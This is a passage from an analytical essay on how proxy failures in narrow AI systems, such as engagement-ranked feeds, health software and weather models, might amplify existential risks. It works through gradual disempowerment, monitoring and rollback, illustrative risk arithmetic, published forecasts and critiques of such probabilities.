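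Kulveit and colleagues address the objection that people would notice the process and coordinate to stop it. They reply that the pressures on the economy, the state and culture reinforce one another. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on influencing politicians and public opinion. Attempts at repair can also move the problem elsewhere. For example, if a government taxes AI profits and gives the money to people who have lost their jobs, those people keep an income but come to depend on a state that no longer needs them. None of this requires any AI system to seek power, or even to depart from its instructions. Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

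*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes from August 2025, disputes much of this. It argues that people would still own capital after they stopped earning wages, so the income from AI would go to human owners. Those who control governments and leading AI companies would have strong reasons to keep control, and they could ask truthful AI advisers to warn them of danger. Their small number would also make coordination easier. The notes therefore predict that power will become concentrated in a small group of people. Their rough estimate is that either this or a catastrophe from misaligned AI is about ten times as likely as everyone losing power while AI remains aligned. They add that a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and respond, perhaps with AI's help, which is a reason to leave much of the work until later.

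The notes' argument is persuasive for the few who would keep their power, but less reassuring for everyone else. In 1959 the Chinese leadership could have stopped the procurement, but the villagers who needed it to stop had no power to make that happen. If narrow systems weakened the disaster defences of people whose labour and votes no longer mattered, those still in power could fix the problem but might have little reason to. The notes also concede that people might come to prefer AI products that flatter them and play down distant risks, so many would not use truthful advice even when it was available.

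Both sides are mainly discussing a future in which AI does most human work. Narrow systems mostly create a more ordinary kind of dependence. An organisation that has dismissed its trained staff would be slower to repair a failure, but nobody would lose their vote.

### A temporary failure can be enough

Even if people eventually correct every failure, those failures can still amplify other existential risks. A failure only has to be in place when the hazard strikes, because the hazard is what has to cause the permanent damage.

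China's government did change course. It cut procurement, and in 1961 it began to import large amounts of grain. The policy was never locked in, but people had died before the government corrected it. Clarke suggests in a footnote that, similarly, a health-advice algorithm that minimises short-term deaths during a pandemic might recommend a complete lockdown that leads to more deaths in the end, through its effects on mental health and prosperity. Dropping the algorithm the following year would not undo those deaths. Clarke leaves it to future work to determine whether such failures add to other existential risks.

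The longer a failure lasts, the more likely it is that another hazard will strike before people correct it. Suppose a severe hazard has a 1% chance of striking in any year. The chance that it strikes during the failure is about 3% if people correct the failure in three years, and about 26% if they take thirty.

Failures can also follow one another. If a new one appears every five years and each lasts for three, society is exposed 60% of the time. Over a century, people would correct all twenty failures, but there would still be about a 45% chance that the hazard strikes during one of them.

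This arithmetic assumes that the hazard arrives at random, but a crisis can cause failures or prolong them. Governments may adopt untested software in a hurry, and the staff who would normally repair it may be ill or busy. In the second part of his post, which is about AI systems that seek influence, Christiano says that an unrecoverable breakdown would probably begin during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. Ordinary faults are also harder to repair at such times. But a crisis also makes some faults obvious and gives people a strong reason to fix them, and early in a slow disaster they might do so in time.

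### Monitoring and rollback

The time for which a failure leaves people exposed has three parts:

exposure = time to detect + time to decide + time to repair

Suppose a fault takes eighteen months to detect, four months to decide to act on, and two months to repair. Halving the repair time would save one month, while halving the detection time would save nine. Software is often quick to change, so the biggest gains usually come from finding the fault and deciding to act on it sooner.

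A platform could find a fault sooner by keeping a randomly chosen group of users on the old version and comparing the groups on something the new version doesn't optimise. Suppose a new ranking formula lowers the share of people who trust official health advice from 70% to 68%. If the platform surveys 1,000 people a month in each group, it will need about four months of answers to have a 50% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. With 10,000 people a month in each group, it would have better than an 80% chance in the first month. Like the feed experiments, the comparison would miss any harm that reached both groups.

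Surveys do little to reveal a weakness that appears only in a disaster, so someone also has to count the region's spare beds and stored food.

An organisation can decide faster if it agrees in advance on what would make it switch back. A health ministry might decide to suspend its planning software if the number of spare beds in a region falls below a set level, whatever the software's other results. Officials would then not have to argue during a crisis about whether the evidence was good enough. The rule works best if a separate body counts the beds, because officials whose careers depend on the figure may start to report beds that have no nurses to staff them.

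Kulveit and colleagues propose monitoring on a larger scale. They would track AI's share of the economy, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of legislation as a rough guide to whether people can still understand it. They would also look for early signs that changes in one part of society were speeding up changes in another. But they list finding the dangerous thresholds as an open research question, so nobody could yet say which reading should trigger action. They also warn that limits on AI usually mean giving up something valuable, and that the more people lose by a limit, the harder they will try to get around it.

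Rollback means returning to an earlier version or to manual work. Organisations can prepare by introducing a new system one region at a time and keeping the old one ready to run. Even then, switching back may not undo all of the new system's effects. For example, X users who turned off the ranking algorithm kept following the accounts they had followed while it was on.

Returning to manual work also requires people who still know how to do it. A hospital could test this by turning off its scheduling software for one day each year and having staff assign beds by hand. The drill would lower the hospital's efficiency score that day, so managers judged on the score would keep holding it only if their superiors required it.

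## How large could the amplification be, and do the benefits outweigh it?

A drill that makes a hospital less efficient for one day is easy to justify. Most remedies have larger downsides, so it helps to know how much existential risk a proxy failure adds. Nobody has measured this, but we can work out what we would need to estimate it and which of the missing numbers matter most.

### Building an estimate

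Suppose a hazard has a 10% chance of occurring this century and a 2% chance of becoming existential if it does. The risk is 10% × 2%, or 0.2%. If proxy failures raise each probability by a fifth, to 12% and 2.4%, the risk becomes 0.288%. That is a relative rise of 44% and an absolute rise of about one chance in 1,100. The relative rise is more than two fifths because the extra damage also applies to the extra disasters. If the failures raise the first probability by a fraction a and the second by a fraction b:

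relative increase in risk = a + b + ab

Some failures affect only one of the two. For content ranking and pandemics, *a* would be close to zero, and the same failure would raise the risk by 20%, to 0.24%.

The figure of a fifth is a placeholder. An analyst could replace it by multiplying the share of time a failure is in place, the share of relevant decisions that depend on the system, and the amount by which the failure raises the probability when both conditions hold. The table shows this calculation for three sets of invented values, with each result applied to both probabilities.

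| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the time a failure is in place | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| Share of decisions that depend on the system | 10% | 50% | 80% |
| Increase in the probability when both apply | 10% | 67% | 100% |
| Average increase in each probability | 0.2% | 20% | 64% |
| Increase in existential risk | 0.4% | 44% | 169% |
| Added risk this century | 1 in 125,000 | 1 in 1,100 | 1 in 300 |

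None of these inputs is absurd, yet the added risk in the last column is more than 400 times that in the first. The table also fixes the underlying risk at 0.2%, though published estimates of such risks vary enormously.

### Published estimates of the underlying risks

Ord's estimates are one person's judgement after long study. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), he puts the existential risk from AI at 10%, from engineered pandemics at one in 30, from nuclear war and climate change at about one in 1,000 each, and from natural pandemics at one in 10,000. He warns that any of his figures could easily be three times too high or too low.

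From June to October 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Participants debated their forecasts in teams and could earn money by persuading one another. The table below shows the overall medians from *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The tournament counted a fall in the human population below 5,000 as extinction, whereas Ord's figures also cover permanent collapse and dystopia.

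| | Ord, next 100 years | Tournament experts, by 2100 | Superforecasters, by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All causes | About 17% | 6% | 1% |
| AI | 10% | 3% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.55% | 0.074% |

The gaps are even wider for pandemics. The superforecasters' median for extinction by any pathogen was about 0.01%, roughly 300 times lower than Ord's figure for engineered pandemics alone, though his figure covers more outcomes. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports that the two groups barely converged after months of debate. The tournament ended a month before ChatGPT's release, so its AI figures are old.

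The superforecasters also gave a 4% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. Dividing their extinction figure by this suggests that about 2% of such wars would lead to extinction, close to the invented figure in the worked example. This estimate is rough because it divides one median by another, and both probabilities are disputed. RAND (2024), a research organisation, assessed global catastrophic risks for the US government and found estimates of the chance of nuclear war this century ranging from negligible to more than 80%. The Sociable, a news site, quotes a later RAND report that found "no plausible way" for AI to cause extinction through nuclear war. If that is right, amplification through nuclear war could matter for existential risk only by causing a permanent collapse or dystopia.

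A newer study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 272 experts directly about AI in late 2025. Over three rounds, the experts rated 24 risks, saw each other's anonymous reasoning and could revise their answers. For 18 of the risks, their average estimate was at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody took additional precautions. The highest was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities.

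These probabilities look far higher than the tournament's because the threshold for a catastrophe is far lower. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and Hurricane Katrina caused over $100 billion in damage. We can't use the figures as estimates of existential risk without knowing how many such events would do permanent damage.

None of these sources estimates how much narrow systems contribute. Saeri and colleagues sorted risks mainly by the kind of harm. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, defines one category as AI that inadvertently generates or spreads false information, which could include both a feed that promotes a misleading story for clicks and a chatbot that invents a fact. RAND comes closer by listing "specification failures", its name for proxy failures, among the ways AI can amplify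 catastrophic risks, with engagement-ranked social media as an example. But it calls the size of the risk "deeply uncertain" and gives no probability of its own. It also found inadequate evidence that AI's effects on existing dangers would lead to a global catastrophe in the period it studied.

Researchers could estimate the contribution of bad objectives by asking experts how the risk would change if the same warning systems and feeds had better ones. Longterm Wiki, an online compilation and secondary source, describes a similar survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, in which AI capabilities raised experts' estimate of the annual chance of an epidemic from 0.3% to 1.5%. That question was about what AI enables people to do, so the fivefold rise doesn't measure the effect of bad objectives.

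### Counting the same risk twice

Multiplying a published estimate by 1.44 would count the failures twice if the estimate already includes them. Someone who forecasts nuclear war presumably takes existing warning software and its faults into account. If 0.2% is the risk with the failures in place, dividing by 1.44 gives the risk without them, about 0.139%. The failures then contribute 0.061 percentage points instead of 0.088. It is also unclear whether Ord's 10% for AI or his figure for nuclear war covers software that accidentally destabilises nuclear deterrence.

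A second kind of double counting arises when causes interact. In the worked example, repairing only the failures that make the hazard more likely would reduce the risk from 0.288% to 0.24%, and so would repairing only those that worsen the outcome. Each repair alone would remove 0.048 percentage points, which adds up to 0.096, but doing both would remove only 0.088.

The discrepancy is much larger when a disaster needs two causes. If a mistaken launch requires both a false alarm and an officer who believes it, removing either would prevent the launch, so an analyst could attribute the whole risk to each. Someone who added up separate estimates for warning software, poor training and great-power rivalry could easily get a total several times the actual risk. It is safer to estimate the effect of a specific package of repairs, with everything else held fixed.

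The categories in the expert survey overlap too. Saeri and colleagues note that an AI system that helped someone make a bioweapon would plausibly fit under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". The chance of at least one catastrophe within five years would be 85% if the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of causing one, but it could be as low as 21.5% if the categories mostly described the same few events.

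### Whether such probabilities mean anything

Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, think governments should not base policy on estimates of AI existential risk. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from millions of earlier accidents. Astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to large ones, and use physics to estimate how large an impact would cause a global catastrophe. There are no comparable precedents or theory for extinction caused by AI. They conclude that the forecasts are guesses, and that putting numbers on them makes them look better founded than they are.

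A good track record doesn't show that a forecaster's estimates of very small risks are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. But under a standard scoring rule, it would take around 100 million forecasts for the first to have a 95% chance of outscoring the second. The same rule imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives a zero chance to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to guess high. People who worry about extinction may also be more likely to take up this kind of forecasting.

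Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is mainly about superintelligent machines, and some inputs to an amplification estimate are easier to justify than the forecasts it criticises. False alarms, disease outbreaks and official decisions happen often enough to count. But the probability that a disaster becomes permanent is as poorly grounded as those forecasts, and every other input is multiplied by it. Good data on feeds and warning systems therefore can't produce a reliable figure for total existential risk.

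Narayanan and Kapoor are less convincing when they say that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. A reader's comment on the essay objects that if risk forecasts are so unreliable, nobody can be confident in this claim either. Their advice is more useful when they recommend policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Many repairs to bad objectives meet these criteria, since hospitals and social media users would benefit from them even in an ordinary year.

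### Comparing repairs without a total

Choosing between repairs often requires less information than estimating the total risk. Suppose one repair would lower the chance that a pandemic becomes existential by 10 to 20%, while another would lower it by 1 to 2% at the same cost. The first is better whatever the underlying risk is, because both percentages apply to the same unknown number.

This works only within a single hazard. Suppose the larger reduction applied to nuclear war and the smaller one to pandemics.

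| | Nuclear risk falls by 10–20% | Pandemic risk falls by 1–2% | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord's figures | 0.01–0.02 points | 0.033–0.067 points | Pandemic repair |
| Superforecasters' medians | 0.007–0.015 points | 0.0001–0.0002 points | Nuclear repair |

Rough comparisons answer the objection well for a health ministry, but less well for a foundation choosing between nuclear and pandemic work, because the foundation's ranking of the two depends on the underlying risks, which are disputed.

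Experts can compare remedies without agreeing on the size of the total risk. For *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) consulted 24 US-based experts to find the most promising ways to lower the probability of a catastrophe. The experts' answers are still judgements, so Narayanan and Kapoor's concerns about shared bias apply to them too.

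### Is everything a risk factor?

Even a perfect estimate might not be useful if the category of existential risk factors is too broad. Bad schools make voters easier to mislead, obesity makes a population more vulnerable to some diseases, and a health minister who communicates poorly may fail to persuade people to get vaccinated. All of these could slightly raise the chance of an existential catastrophe. If they all count as existential risk factors, the label gives us no reason to worry about ranking software more than about bad schools. It may also make an ordinary problem seem more urgent than the evidence warrants.

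Institutions do use such broad categories. The International Science Council's *Hazards with escalation potential* (2023) started with 302 hazards and identified ten that could escalate globally. It then added climate change and AI as processes that could "create, modify or amplify" other hazards, vulnerabilities and exposures.

Ord's subtraction narrows the category somewhat, since it requires that people could attain a lower level of the factor. A stricter test would also require a named hazard, a mechanism with some evidence, and an effect large enough to alter a decision. The claim that social media is an existential risk factor fails this test because it specifies neither the hazard nor the alternative. Researchers can check a more specific claim, such as that ranking health posts by comments lowers vaccination and ranking them by quality would raise it. They would still have to show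 that the difference could matter in a disaster severe enough to threaten humanity's future.

The objection is right that many factors will turn out to be trivial. With the low values in the first table, the failures would be a real factor but would add only one chance in 125,000, and few governments would change a policy because of that alone.

### Where the argument directs attention

AlgorithmWatch, an advocacy organisation that studies automated decision-making, argues in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) that long-term risk calculations favour imagined catastrophes over present injustice. Even a 1% chance of extinction, multiplied by an almost unlimited number of future people, outweighs any harm to people alive now. The calculation has no natural place for rights or dignity, though it looks neutral because everyone opposes extinction. It can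 also help companies present themselves as responsible while they avoid accountability for current harms.

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues add that governments and researchers have limited attention. They fear that a campaign against extinction by rogue AI would divert it from climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and from AI's effects on workers and privacy. They also think flawed, less intelligent systems are more likely than a superintelligence to cause mass death.

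Much of this supports studying amplification. Loi and colleagues think long-term risk research may neglect complicated causal chains, though they acknowledge that showing such a bias would need empirical research. In their example, human rights violations erode democracy, countries then fail to coordinate, and nobody can respond properly to an existential threat. They consider this about as plausible a route to collapse as misaligned AI. A better objective for a feed could reduce harm today and make that chain less likely.

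The concern about priorities remains. If researchers valued repairing the health-cost software only for its effect on existential risk, they might abandon the repair for work with a slightly larger effect on extinction risk. Black patients who missed out on care had a claim to fair treatment whether or not another pandemic came. Amplification can be an additional reason to repair a system, but the other reasons still hold if its estimated effect is tiny.

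### Benefits for the same hazards

Software also helps people prevent and survive disasters. RAND expects AI to help detect and reduce risks from pandemics, asteroids and climate change. FAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026), a briefing for US policymakers, lists better data analysis and forecasting among AI's benefits. Neither measures how much these potential benefits lower the chance of a global catastrophe.

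Using AI for the same task can both reduce and amplify a risk. RAND suggests that AI could reduce environmental damage where people lack information or make poor decisions. It also describes farming software that speeds up deforestation because it maximises output and its objective leaves out the value of forests.

One measured benefit of AI is better weather forecasting. In February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts put an AI model into regular service and reported that it outperformed physics-based models by up to 20% on some measures. Better forecasts give people more time to prepare for storms and floods, but ordinary storms are far from existential threats.

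The AI model also shows that a useful system can have a flawed proxy. Its designers trained it to minimise the squared difference between forecast and outcome. Suppose a storm will drop 100 millimetres of rain on one of two equally likely towns. A forecast of 50 millimetres for both has a squared error of 2,500 per town. Picking one town has an average squared error of 5,000, because the pick is wrong half the time. Training on this proxy therefore pushes the model to forecast moderate rain for both towns, and neither gets a flood warning. In July 2025 the centre added a version that produces a range of possible forecasts and is trained on a different score. It can show each town a 50% chance of heavy rain.

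For the hazard with an underlying risk of 0.2%, we can suppose that software cuts each probability by 25% through better detection and planning, while its proxy failures raise each by 20%. These figures are also invented.

| | Hazard occurs | Becomes existential if it does | Existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No software | 10% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Software with proxy failures | 9% | 1.8% | 0.162% |
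| Software with the failures repaired | 7.5% | 1.5% | 0.1125% |

The software lowers the risk by 19% even with its failures, so banning it would be a mistake. But the failures add 0.0495 percentage points to the risk, about one chance in 2,000, compared with the same software after repair. A repair could still be a bad idea if it was very expensive or removed most of the benefits.

When benefits and harms affect different hazards, we have to compare the absolute changes in risk. On Ord's figures, software that halved the risk from natural pandemics would remove one chance in 20,000, while software that raised the risk from engineered pandemics by 1% would add one chance in 3,000. Reducing many modest risks could therefore fail to offset a small increase in a large one. The increase from engineered pandemics would be far smaller on the superforecasters' much lower estimates for pathogens.

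Nobody has reliable figures for both the amplification and the benefits. The experiments on content ranking, for instance, compare one kind of feed with another, which helps in choosing a better objective but can't show whether social media as a whole makes disasters more or less survivable.

### Can pathway modelling narrow the range?

Engineers who assess nuclear power plants often use probabilistic risk assessment, in which they break an accident into a sequence of events, estimate the probability of each and combine the results. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, apply this method to general-purpose AI systems. They argue that existing AI assessments often rely on selective tests and undocumented assumptions, and that assessors rarely make a serious attempt to cover the direct and indirect ways AI could harm society.

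*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) presents flowcharts for six risks, from biological weapons to a war caused by an AI race. Each flowchart runs from a source of danger to the final harm and includes points where people could intervene. Chin covers only one scenario per risk and assigns no probabilities or severities. In the geopolitical scenario, tension builds until "any event" sets off a war, and it would be hard to put a probability on that step.

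Adding measurements to such a model could narrow its estimates considerably. In the first table, the average increase in each probability ranged from 0.2% to 64%, a factor of 320. Suppose researchers found that failures are present half the time and that half the relevant decisions depend on the system. If the effect of each failure remained as uncertain as before, the range would shrink to between 2.5% and 25%, a factor of ten. Audits of deployed software and records of how often officials follow its advice could supply both measurements.

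Measuring the inputs would not settle which model to use. RAND describes uncertainty as deep when experts can't agree on how the main forces are related, let alone on the probabilities. One pandemic model might assume that people start to trust health officials again once a disease is obviously deadly, while another might assume that years of hostile posts have made this impossible. With the same data on feeds, the two could produce very different estimates of the final damage. Smaller outbreaks would provide only limited evidence about which assumption is better.
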